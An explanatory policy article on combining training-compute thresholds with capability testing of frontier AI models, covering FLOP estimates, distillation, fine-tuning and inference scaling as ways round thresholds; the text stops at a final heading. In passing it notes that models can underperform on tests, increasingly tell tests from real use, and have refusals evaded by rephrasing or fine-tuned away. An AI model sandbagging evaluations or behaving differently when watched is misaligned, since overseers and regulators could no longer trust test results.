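# Pairing compute rules with safety checks on AI models that reach capability thresholds

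## What does it mean to pair compute rules with checks on the model itself?

Pairing compute rules with checks on the model is an approach to regulating advanced artificial intelligence. A government first identifies models that might be dangerous by how much computation was used to train them, because that figure is easy to obtain. Testers, auditors or officials then examine those models directly to learn what they can do and whether the developer's safety claims are true. A complete version of the approach also catches models that reach the same abilities with little computation.

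### Compute, training and inference

A modern general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. An algorithm repeatedly runs data through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training is the long first run over a huge and varied dataset, much of it text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. A developer can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model's training path is the way it acquired its abilities. Inference is the process of running the finished model to produce an answer.

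Compute is the computing work that chips do at any of these stages. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a number that recurs in US law, would occupy a little over 10,000 such chips for a year. Real runs need more because chips rarely work at their rated speed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the chip time for such a run would cost roughly $70 million, compared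 with $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP.

There is no agreed standard for which stages to include in the compute total. Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone, since fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent and recounting after every small update would be burdensome. The EU's AI Act instead uses a cumulative figure that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The choice mattered less when most improvements came from pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

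### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Anyone who knows how much compute was used to train a model can quickly tell whether the rule applies. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, above which the developer must add safeguards or submit to further checks. To tell whether a model has reached that level, someone has to run an evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do or tends to do, and then judge the result.

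Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would use compute as an initial filter and capability as the main trigger for added safety measures. They also describe risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation, for example, limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler et al. think risk thresholds would ideally be the basis for decisions about AI too, but they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable for this.

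### Why regulators started with compute

Compute thresholds had practical attractions. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will need from the size of the planned network and the amount of data, and has good reason to do so before starting because training is expensive. Officials can therefore step in early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using the threshold to trigger audits before a run starts, and argues that the burden on industry would be light because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and they do so once or twice a year. Outsiders can check the compute figure without seeing the model's design, since cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hour. Because chips are physical objects, governments can also trace and withhold them in a way they cannot with data or algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory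 Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips.

The compute figure leaves out most of what a safety official wants to know. Compute predicts a model's loss, the error in its predictions, fairly well. Loss predicts abilities less well, and whether those abilities lead to harm depends on who uses the model and what defences society has. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, even though they favour compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, finds that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened.

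The compute count also doesn't reveal important changes that take little compute. Suppose a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, and the new owner of a copy fine-tunes the refusals away. The two models' FLOP totals might differ by 1 per cent, and an official couldn't tell from any record of chip use which one a given user had.

### Where the idea came from

Governments introduced compute thresholds at about the same time as companies introduced capability thresholds. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government, describe how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No model then known exceeded the general threshold, though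 the largest training runs probably did in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. These frameworks set thresholds for abilities in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattack and autonomous action. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds of some kind, and twelve published or updated such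 frameworks in 2025. California and New York have since written the 10²⁶ threshold into state law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

### The four tasks of a combined system

A system that combines compute rules with checks on the model has to find the models that may need checking, measure what they can do, verify the safety claims made about them, and act on the results. Compute records help more with some of these tasks than with others.

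Compute rules help most with finding the models to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips checks for that notice before granting access to them. Neither step requires anyone to examine the model itself. But such records reveal only the models that used a great many chips, so officials need other ways to find the rest, such as test scores, tips from staff, or a power of designation like the Commission's.

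Measuring a model's capabilities requires testing the model itself. Testers score its answers to a fixed set of questions or red-team it. Both methods require elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability, and a tester who skips it will understate what a determined user could get from the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Before training starts, a developer can know how many FLOP it will use, but the developer can reliably learn the model's abilities only afterwards, which makes it hard to predict whether a capability-based law will apply.

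Verification means checking a claim without having to trust the party who makes it. A developer's own test report remains an unverified claim until someone independent has repeated or observed the tests. Chip records can help reveal a training run that the developer failed to declare, or a compute total that does not fit the model it described. But they cannot establish how the model behaves. To check that, a verifier needs at least to be able to question the model, and sometimes needs access to its weights, the training records or the staff.

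Acting on the result of a model check requires legal power and a rule fixed in advance. According to Koessler and colleagues, a developer may go ahead if its model falls below the capability threshold, or if the model is above it and adequate safeguards are in place. A state can enforce the result by denying chips or cloud capacity to a developer that ignores it.

How far the action should go is disputed. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for US legislation. It includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent auditors with employee-level access, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). It would also let the government block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative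 Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and pointed to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have drafted.

### "Cannot", "will not" and "was tested"

Suppose a company announces that it has tested a model for biological risk and that the model is safe to release. The company might mean that the model cannot give substantial help with a biological weapon, that it could but will not, or only that the company ran the tests its policy calls for. Each claim needs different evidence and should reassure outsiders to a different degree.

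"It cannot do X" is a capability claim, and one successful attempt refutes it. Failed attempts support it only as far as the testers tried hard, since a better prompt or a round of fine-tuning might succeed. A true capability claim is valuable because it holds for every user, including someone who steals the weights, at least until someone trains the model further. Developers have found such claims hard to sustain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In effect, these developers stopped claiming that their models could not give this help and relied instead on the claim that they would not.

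That fallback is a claim about how the model behaves, which depends on the conditions. A model may refuse a plain request but comply when the user rephrases it or breaks it into smaller steps, and the Safety Report says these techniques still sometimes work. The Report also finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the claim may hold only until a user removes the safeguards.

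"It was trained and tested as stated" is a process claim, meaning a claim about the model's history. Logs, chip records and witnesses can support it. The UN board lists several such facts that outsiders could verify now or in the near future: how much compute a developer used and how it divided that between training and inference, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer kept to its declared safety tests. The board considers current methods for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. The claims that outsiders can best confirm are therefore the ones least directly related to harm. A developer can follow its published procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model if the procedure was poor.

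### Two models with the same abilities

Suppose two models do equally well on every test of help with biological weapons, and both exceed the capability threshold. A large company trained one from scratch with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A small company collected that model's answers and trained a much smaller network on them with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one seventy-fifth as much. The compute thresholds in California and New York cover the large company's model but not the distilled one. The EU's threshold also covers only the large company's model, unless the compute used to generate the answers brings the distilled model's total above 10²⁵ FLOP or the Commission designates that model.

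A person planning an attack could get the same help from either model. The danger depends on the model's abilities and safeguards, not on how much was spent on chips. The distilled model may even deserve closer scrutiny, because its maker could have copied the original's answers without having the large company's safeguards or testing staff. How a model was trained does affect how to check it. For instance, the small company can't vouch for how the original model was trained, so any claim it makes about the training process is incomplete. That is a reason to rely more on direct tests of the distilled model, but not a reason to exempt it.

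Equal ability is an assumption here, and real copies may be less capable. ChinaTalk's essay *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the American lead. The essay describes distillation as only one way of following, along with reusing proven efficiency gains and outright theft. It also criticizes the loose use of the word "distillation" for very different things.

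Lowering the compute threshold far enough to catch the distilled model would also catch many others. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted over 200 models at or above 10²³ FLOP and judged that the smaller general-purpose ones had not yet posed extreme risks. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the costs would weigh most on small developers, while well-funded laboratories could absorb them. It puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. The distilled model in the example would still fall below the proposed threshold. To cover it without burdening hundreds of harmless models, a regulator has to let demonstrated ability bring a model into scope regardless of its compute,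 and keep the compute threshold for early warning of the largest training runs.

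## How closely does training compute track what a model can do?

Among models built at about the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. The relationship is much weaker between models from different years, or when one developer has put far more work into post-training than another. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore corresponds to a different level of ability each year, and researchers disagree widely on how fast that level changes.

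### Counting the compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For every token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: a multiplication and an addition when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in California and New York.

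Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the parameters active for each token should be counted. A comment in the forum thread *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese model trained to reason at length before answering. With those figures, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

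The formula covers a single pass of training on a fixed body of text, which used to account for nearly all training compute. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each problem, and the compute used depends on the number and length of those attempts, so it can't be estimated from the size of the text dataset. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that until recently most language models used 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. It also cites an estimate that developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 100 per cent in eight months, and the formula would miss half of the total.

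A large model can write training text, called synthetic data, for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the large one. Including it would put every model trained on the output of a 10²⁶ FLOP model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but excluding it would leave out most of the compute behind the small model's capabilities.

Developers also use compute for experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Because this work doesn't directly produce the released model's weights, there is a reasonable case for leaving it out of the model's compute figure. But experiments help developers find methods that need a smaller final run, so a company that uses a lot of compute to find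 efficient methods can report a low figure for the model that benefits from them.

### The 2024 argument over compute thresholds

The main published cases for and against compute thresholds date from summer 2024, before the first models with large-scale reasoning training appeared.

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk but defend it as an "initial filter". They argue that a filter has to be easy to apply and available before the model exists, and that the better measures of danger meet neither requirement. Developers can also manipulate capability tests, either by choosing ones that make a model look less dangerous or by making the model underperform. Compute is harder to game because a developer that cuts compute while keeping the same algorithms gets a weaker model, so avoiding the threshold also reduces the danger. They compare the filter to the EU's Digital Services Act,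 which requires a risk assessment from any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If later capability tests showed that some of a developer's precautions were unnecessary, the developer could drop them.

They also wrote that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but was unlikely to let models "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

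Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research arm, Cohere For AI, called the compute thresholds then in force "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. On a public leaderboard, the average of the best daily scores by models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. She attributed much of the improvement to better data and to techniques that add little or nothing to training FLOP.

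Her second complaint was that regulators can't justify a particular threshold without being able to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. The "scaling laws" that link compute to loss help little with that, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities scale smoothly, as code generation has across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while others are erratic. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. She thought the US threshold of 10²³ for biological models had already proved a poor choice, because one protein model exceeded it sixfold without any clear increase in risk. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether a threshold made sense for biology.

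Hooker also thought the laws defined FLOP too loosely. For example, they didn't explain how to count FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model or a product that chains several models together. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage without considering whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

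Part of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks because it sorts models by parameters, which are only one of the two factors in the compute formula. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 5.3 × 10²³ needed to train one with 176 billion parameters on half a trillion tokens. The leaderboard does show that size is a bad guide to ability, but small models' improvement could have come partly from developers training them on far more text.

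Despite their titles, both sides want compute combined with other measures, and neither would use compute to decide which safeguards a model needs. They disagree about the first step. Hooker would replace the single number with an index of several metrics, including benchmarks for the specific risks a government worries about, and would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year. Transformer's 2024 opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* objects that testing every new model directly for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, which startups could least afford. That objection is weaker against an index of ordinary benchmarks, which are cheap to run. The stronger objection to the index is that it produces a result only after training, when a thief could already steal the weights.

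### What later evidence shows

The clearest evidence that compute matters comes from comparing models that differ in little else. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* treats them as a natural experiment, assuming that Meta's methods barely improved in that time. It fits a curve to their benchmark scores and uses it to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given about ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as the curve predicted or better.

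The pattern is similar across developers, but with more scatter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI finds that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP barely beat random guessing. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. But newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 outperform older ones trained with the same compute, according to *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025). Epoch AI also left many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, out of the trend because it had no compute estimates for them.

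A single test can mislead, and strong models eventually reach its ceiling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a scale that combines nearly 40 benchmarks so that models from different years can be compared. Epoch AI reports that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date, but their effects are hard to separate because later models tend to have more compute and better methods. A reader of the index commented that the best open-weight models seemed to use about a tenth of the compute of the best closed ones. The reply was that this mostly reflected missing data, because compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

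GPT-5 is the best-known exception to the trend. Earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Reasoning training, which developers learned to scale up around September 2024, explains the difference. By a rough estimate, it let them match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same result.

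OpenAI could have applied the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had while competitors were catching up. On this account, the drop in compute was temporary, and GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

The 2024 prediction seems to hold up in part. A tenfold saving is within the 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler gave for post-training, and well short of several orders of magnitude. Their expectation of gradual change looks less sound, since one technique shifted the relationship by a factor of ten within about a year. Transformer's claim that the frontier models have consistently been those with the most compute held up worst. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but most state-of-the-art models used less than three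 times GPT-4's compute. Llama 4 Behemoth used more and didn't clearly beat its best competitors.

A compute threshold can work as a filter without ranking models correctly, as long as it is set where it catches the ones that matter. If a GPT-5 100 times larger than GPT-4 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, then GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵. Three times that is still well below the US state threshold of 10²⁶. On these rough figures, the US state threshold would have missed most of the leading models of 2023 to 2025, while the EU's would have caught many of them.

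It is much harder to tell how closely compute tracks ability for the models of 2026. OpenAI has begun to release GPT-6 Astra, but checking Epoch AI's forecast requires an estimate of the model's training compute, and outsiders usually have little information about closed models. EconoTimes reported 10²⁷ FLOP, but that is a rough figure for leading models as a group. A regulator with legal power to demand the number can check more easily than a researcher, but public studies of how well compute predicts ability now rely heavily on older and open models.

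Policy advice has come to rely less on training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends against using it alone, partly because governments might have to revise the threshold very often. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that compute is still a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but no basis for governing what happens to a model afterwards.

### How fast does the compute for a given ability fall?

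Developers find better network designs, data and training methods every year, so a given level of ability takes less compute to reach. This is called algorithmic efficiency, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes it as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

Estimates differ widely on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that it fell about threefold a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common scale even when they took different tests. The highest figures come from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic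 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to catch up with an existing ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

The time it takes for the required compute to fall tenfold is 12 months divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor. The last column shows how much compute an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take after two years at each rate.

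| Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6× | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16× | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 60× | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

If training a model to have some ability takes just over the US state compute threshold today, then at the slowest of these rates it would still take slightly more than the EU threshold in two years. At the fastest rate, a developer could reach the same ability by then with less than 1/300 of the EU threshold.

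The gap is partly due to measuring different things. The threefold figure leaves out post-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. MIRI includes post-training and draws its trend line through the most compute-efficient models of their time. MIRI's estimate may overstate progress, because newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training or to have been trained for the tests. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so part of the apparent saving is compute moved from training to use. That last objection matters much less to a regulator whose threshold counts only training compute than to someone measuring scientific progress, because a model that reaches a dangerous ability by using more compute when it answers still falls under the threshold.

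The data can't yet show how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability is falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that it falls at least severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

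Efficiency gains do not appear everywhere at once, which somewhat helps the case for compute thresholds. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that continues, the developers with the most chips will tend to find the big improvements first, and a compute rule will already cover many of those developers. The rule will work less well later, when others reuse the methods with far less compute.

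### Fixed and relative thresholds

A government can respond by fixing a number and revising it, as the EU allows the Commission to do, or by setting a threshold that moves automatically with the frontier. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Hooker's threshold of the top 5 to 10 per cent is also relative, but it compares models by their scores on an index.

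Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a relative threshold of a tenth of the largest run are then equal. Suppose also that the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the past rate Epoch AI found, and that efficiency improves threefold a year, a cautious rate. After two years, the largest run uses 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the relative threshold has risen to 2.5 × 10²⁷, while the fixed threshold is still 10²⁶.

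Both rules cover the new largest model. A mid-sized company's model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above the fixed threshold but far below the relative one. Because of two years of better methods, it can do what would take 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, so it is more capable than any model that now exists. A relative threshold would still exempt it, simply because others had moved further ahead. Neither rule covers a follower's model that matches today's 10²⁶ FLOP models using 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

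The fixed threshold has the opposite fault, since it covers more and more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will have exceeded 10²⁶, with the number growing faster each year. If testing has shown by then that such models are harmless, most of the scrutiny they receive will be wasted, but if it has shown that they are dangerous, their number is a reason to hire more testers. A relative threshold wrongly includes fewer models, but it always covers the largest training runs, even if they are inefficient and produce mediocre models, or if society has long since learned to manage what the leading models can do.

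Measuring the frontier by ability instead of compute avoids the problem of large training runs that waste compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which cites pre-training compute as a proxy that went wrong, defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. A model that qualified because it could help with a biological weapon would stop qualifying once it was more than a year behind, even though it would help an attacker as much as before. By then the ability would probably be widespread, since Epoch AI, in its review of 2025, expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be available without restriction in under a year.

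Efficiency gains give regulators reasons both to lower the compute threshold and to raise it, which Heim and Koessler acknowledge as a possible regulatory dilemma. Lowering it keeps covering models with a given ability as they take less compute to train, but also brings in startups and academics. Raising it keeps the workload manageable, but leaves smaller models with the same ability unexamined. Transformer's defence of thresholds left the question open and argued only that they help spot abilities when they first emerge. A threshold that moves with the largest training runs suits that purpose. To track an ability that has already emerged, a regulator has to fix the level of ability and test for it, because the number of FLOP needed to reach that level will keep changing.

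## Which training paths escape a compute threshold?

A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training with little compute, or by using compute the rule doesn't count, such as that used to train an earlier model or answer requests. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four such techniques: fine-tuning an existing model, using one to train another, expanding one, and using more compute for each answer. Reinforcement learning and added software can have the same effect. Spreading training over many sites doesn't change the total compute, but makes it hard for anyone outside the company to add up.

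### Fine-tuning and expansion

Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Tracking all of it would overwhelm a regulator, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute.

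They derive the figure from a 2022 scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The loss figures in that study had a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, so they take a 2 per cent improvement as the smallest that is clearly not chance. The extra compute needed for it is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4 per cent

This rule would catch a developer who disguises a second round of general training as fine-tuning. But it measures danger poorly, because loss averages over every kind of text and an attacker may need only one narrow ability. Pistillo and Villalobos chart three families of models whose test scores rose after fine-tuning that took less than 10 per cent of their training compute. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers has logs of the work. But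 when someone fine-tunes a downloaded copy in private, there may be no record to inspect, so officials would have to test the modified model.

In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained network and continues training. The expanded network learns faster than a new one of the same size. Published reductions in training compute range from 20 to 76 per cent. The largest would cut a 10²⁶ FLOP run to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so expansion alone could bring that model under the US state threshold but not the EU's. The training log would show that the run started from existing weights, but a cloud bill for the second stage would not.

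### Distillation

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, a method called distillation, can use up to about ten times less compute. The evidence is mixed, and all of it predates 2025. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, which is only a 2.5-fold reduction, while a small model called MiniMA reportedly took 50 times less. Several of their other examples compare the sizes of the student and teacher rather than the compute used.

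These savings also don't account for running the teacher model. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured the energy used at each stage of distillation and found that preparing the teacher's output took a nearly fixed amount. A developer who trains one small student may therefore save nothing overall, but one who reuses the same output for many students uses less energy per student. This creates a problem for any rule that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate answers, then trains ten students on them with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. If every student's total includes all the compute used to generate the answers, each total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold. If that compute is divided equally among the students, each total is 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

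A distilled model may be weaker than its scores on common tests suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it fell well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though it did better than earlier open-weight models. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if a distilled model learns mainly from the answers another model gives, since American developers restrict answers about cyberattacks. Without Moonshot's training records, this explanation remains a guess.

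Those records would be the best evidence of distillation. The teacher's developer may also notice accounts that collect answers in bulk. Similar answers from the two models are weaker evidence, because AI-written text is now widespread on the web and a developer can train on it by accident.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning escapes a threshold only if the rule, or the person estimating the total, counts pre-training alone. How much this matters depends on reinforcement learning's share of training compute, which outsiders can rarely establish. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a fifth more than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ that the pre-training formula gives. Post-training may account for the difference, but Epoch AI's table doesn't break the total down. Reinforcement learning's share could be much larger at companies that have since scaled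 it up.

A developer can't freely replace pre-training with reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that took models saved at different points in pre-training and spent the rest of a fixed compute budget on reinforcement learning. More pre-training was the better use of compute when the starting model was weak, but a larger share was better spent on reinforcement learning once the model was strong. For the larger models, extra reinforcement learning barely changed the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while more pre-training could raise it. A developer aiming for high ability mainly through reinforcement learning therefore needs a capable model to start from.

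### Spending compute on answers instead of training

A model can often do better without any more training compute if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute lets a developer reach the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. Performance usually levels off beyond that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

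These ratios come from a 2023 analysis that predates reasoning models. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, also describes a drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ training FLOP, but it repeats the argument from Pistillo and Villalobos rather than reporting a new measurement.

The table compares a large model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one trained with 10²⁴ to show what the trade costs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the small model normally uses about 10¹¹ FLOP for inference, the amount needed to produce one token. Since this figure grows with the square root of training compute, the large model needs about 10¹² FLOP per token. The table assumes answers of 1,000 tokens and uses Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP of chip time costs $70 million.

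| | Large model | Small model, 100× inference | Small model, 1,000× inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute per answer | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Cost of a billion answers | $0.7 million | $7 million | $70 million |
| Cost of 10,000 answers | $7 | $70 | $700 |

The small model costs about $69 million less to train. A company serving a billion answers a day would spend that saving in 11 days if each answer used 100 times the normal inference, or in one day at 1,000 times. At realistic chip speeds, the costs would be higher. Chips for inference are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

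Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest that this path may be less of a concern than expected. That is reasonable for mass-market products, but not for an attacker who needs only 10,000 good answers and can get them for a few hundred dollars. Recent tests also point to low costs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight.

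Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any extra inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the model's total. This is easy to get wrong. In their own example, they treat a rise from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ FLOP as a thousandfold increase when it is ten-thousandfold. A larger problem is that users, not developers, often decide how much inference compute to use, and people who run open-weight models privately don't report their use to anyone. A regulator can more easily test the model with a large inference budget before release.

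### Added tools and scattered training

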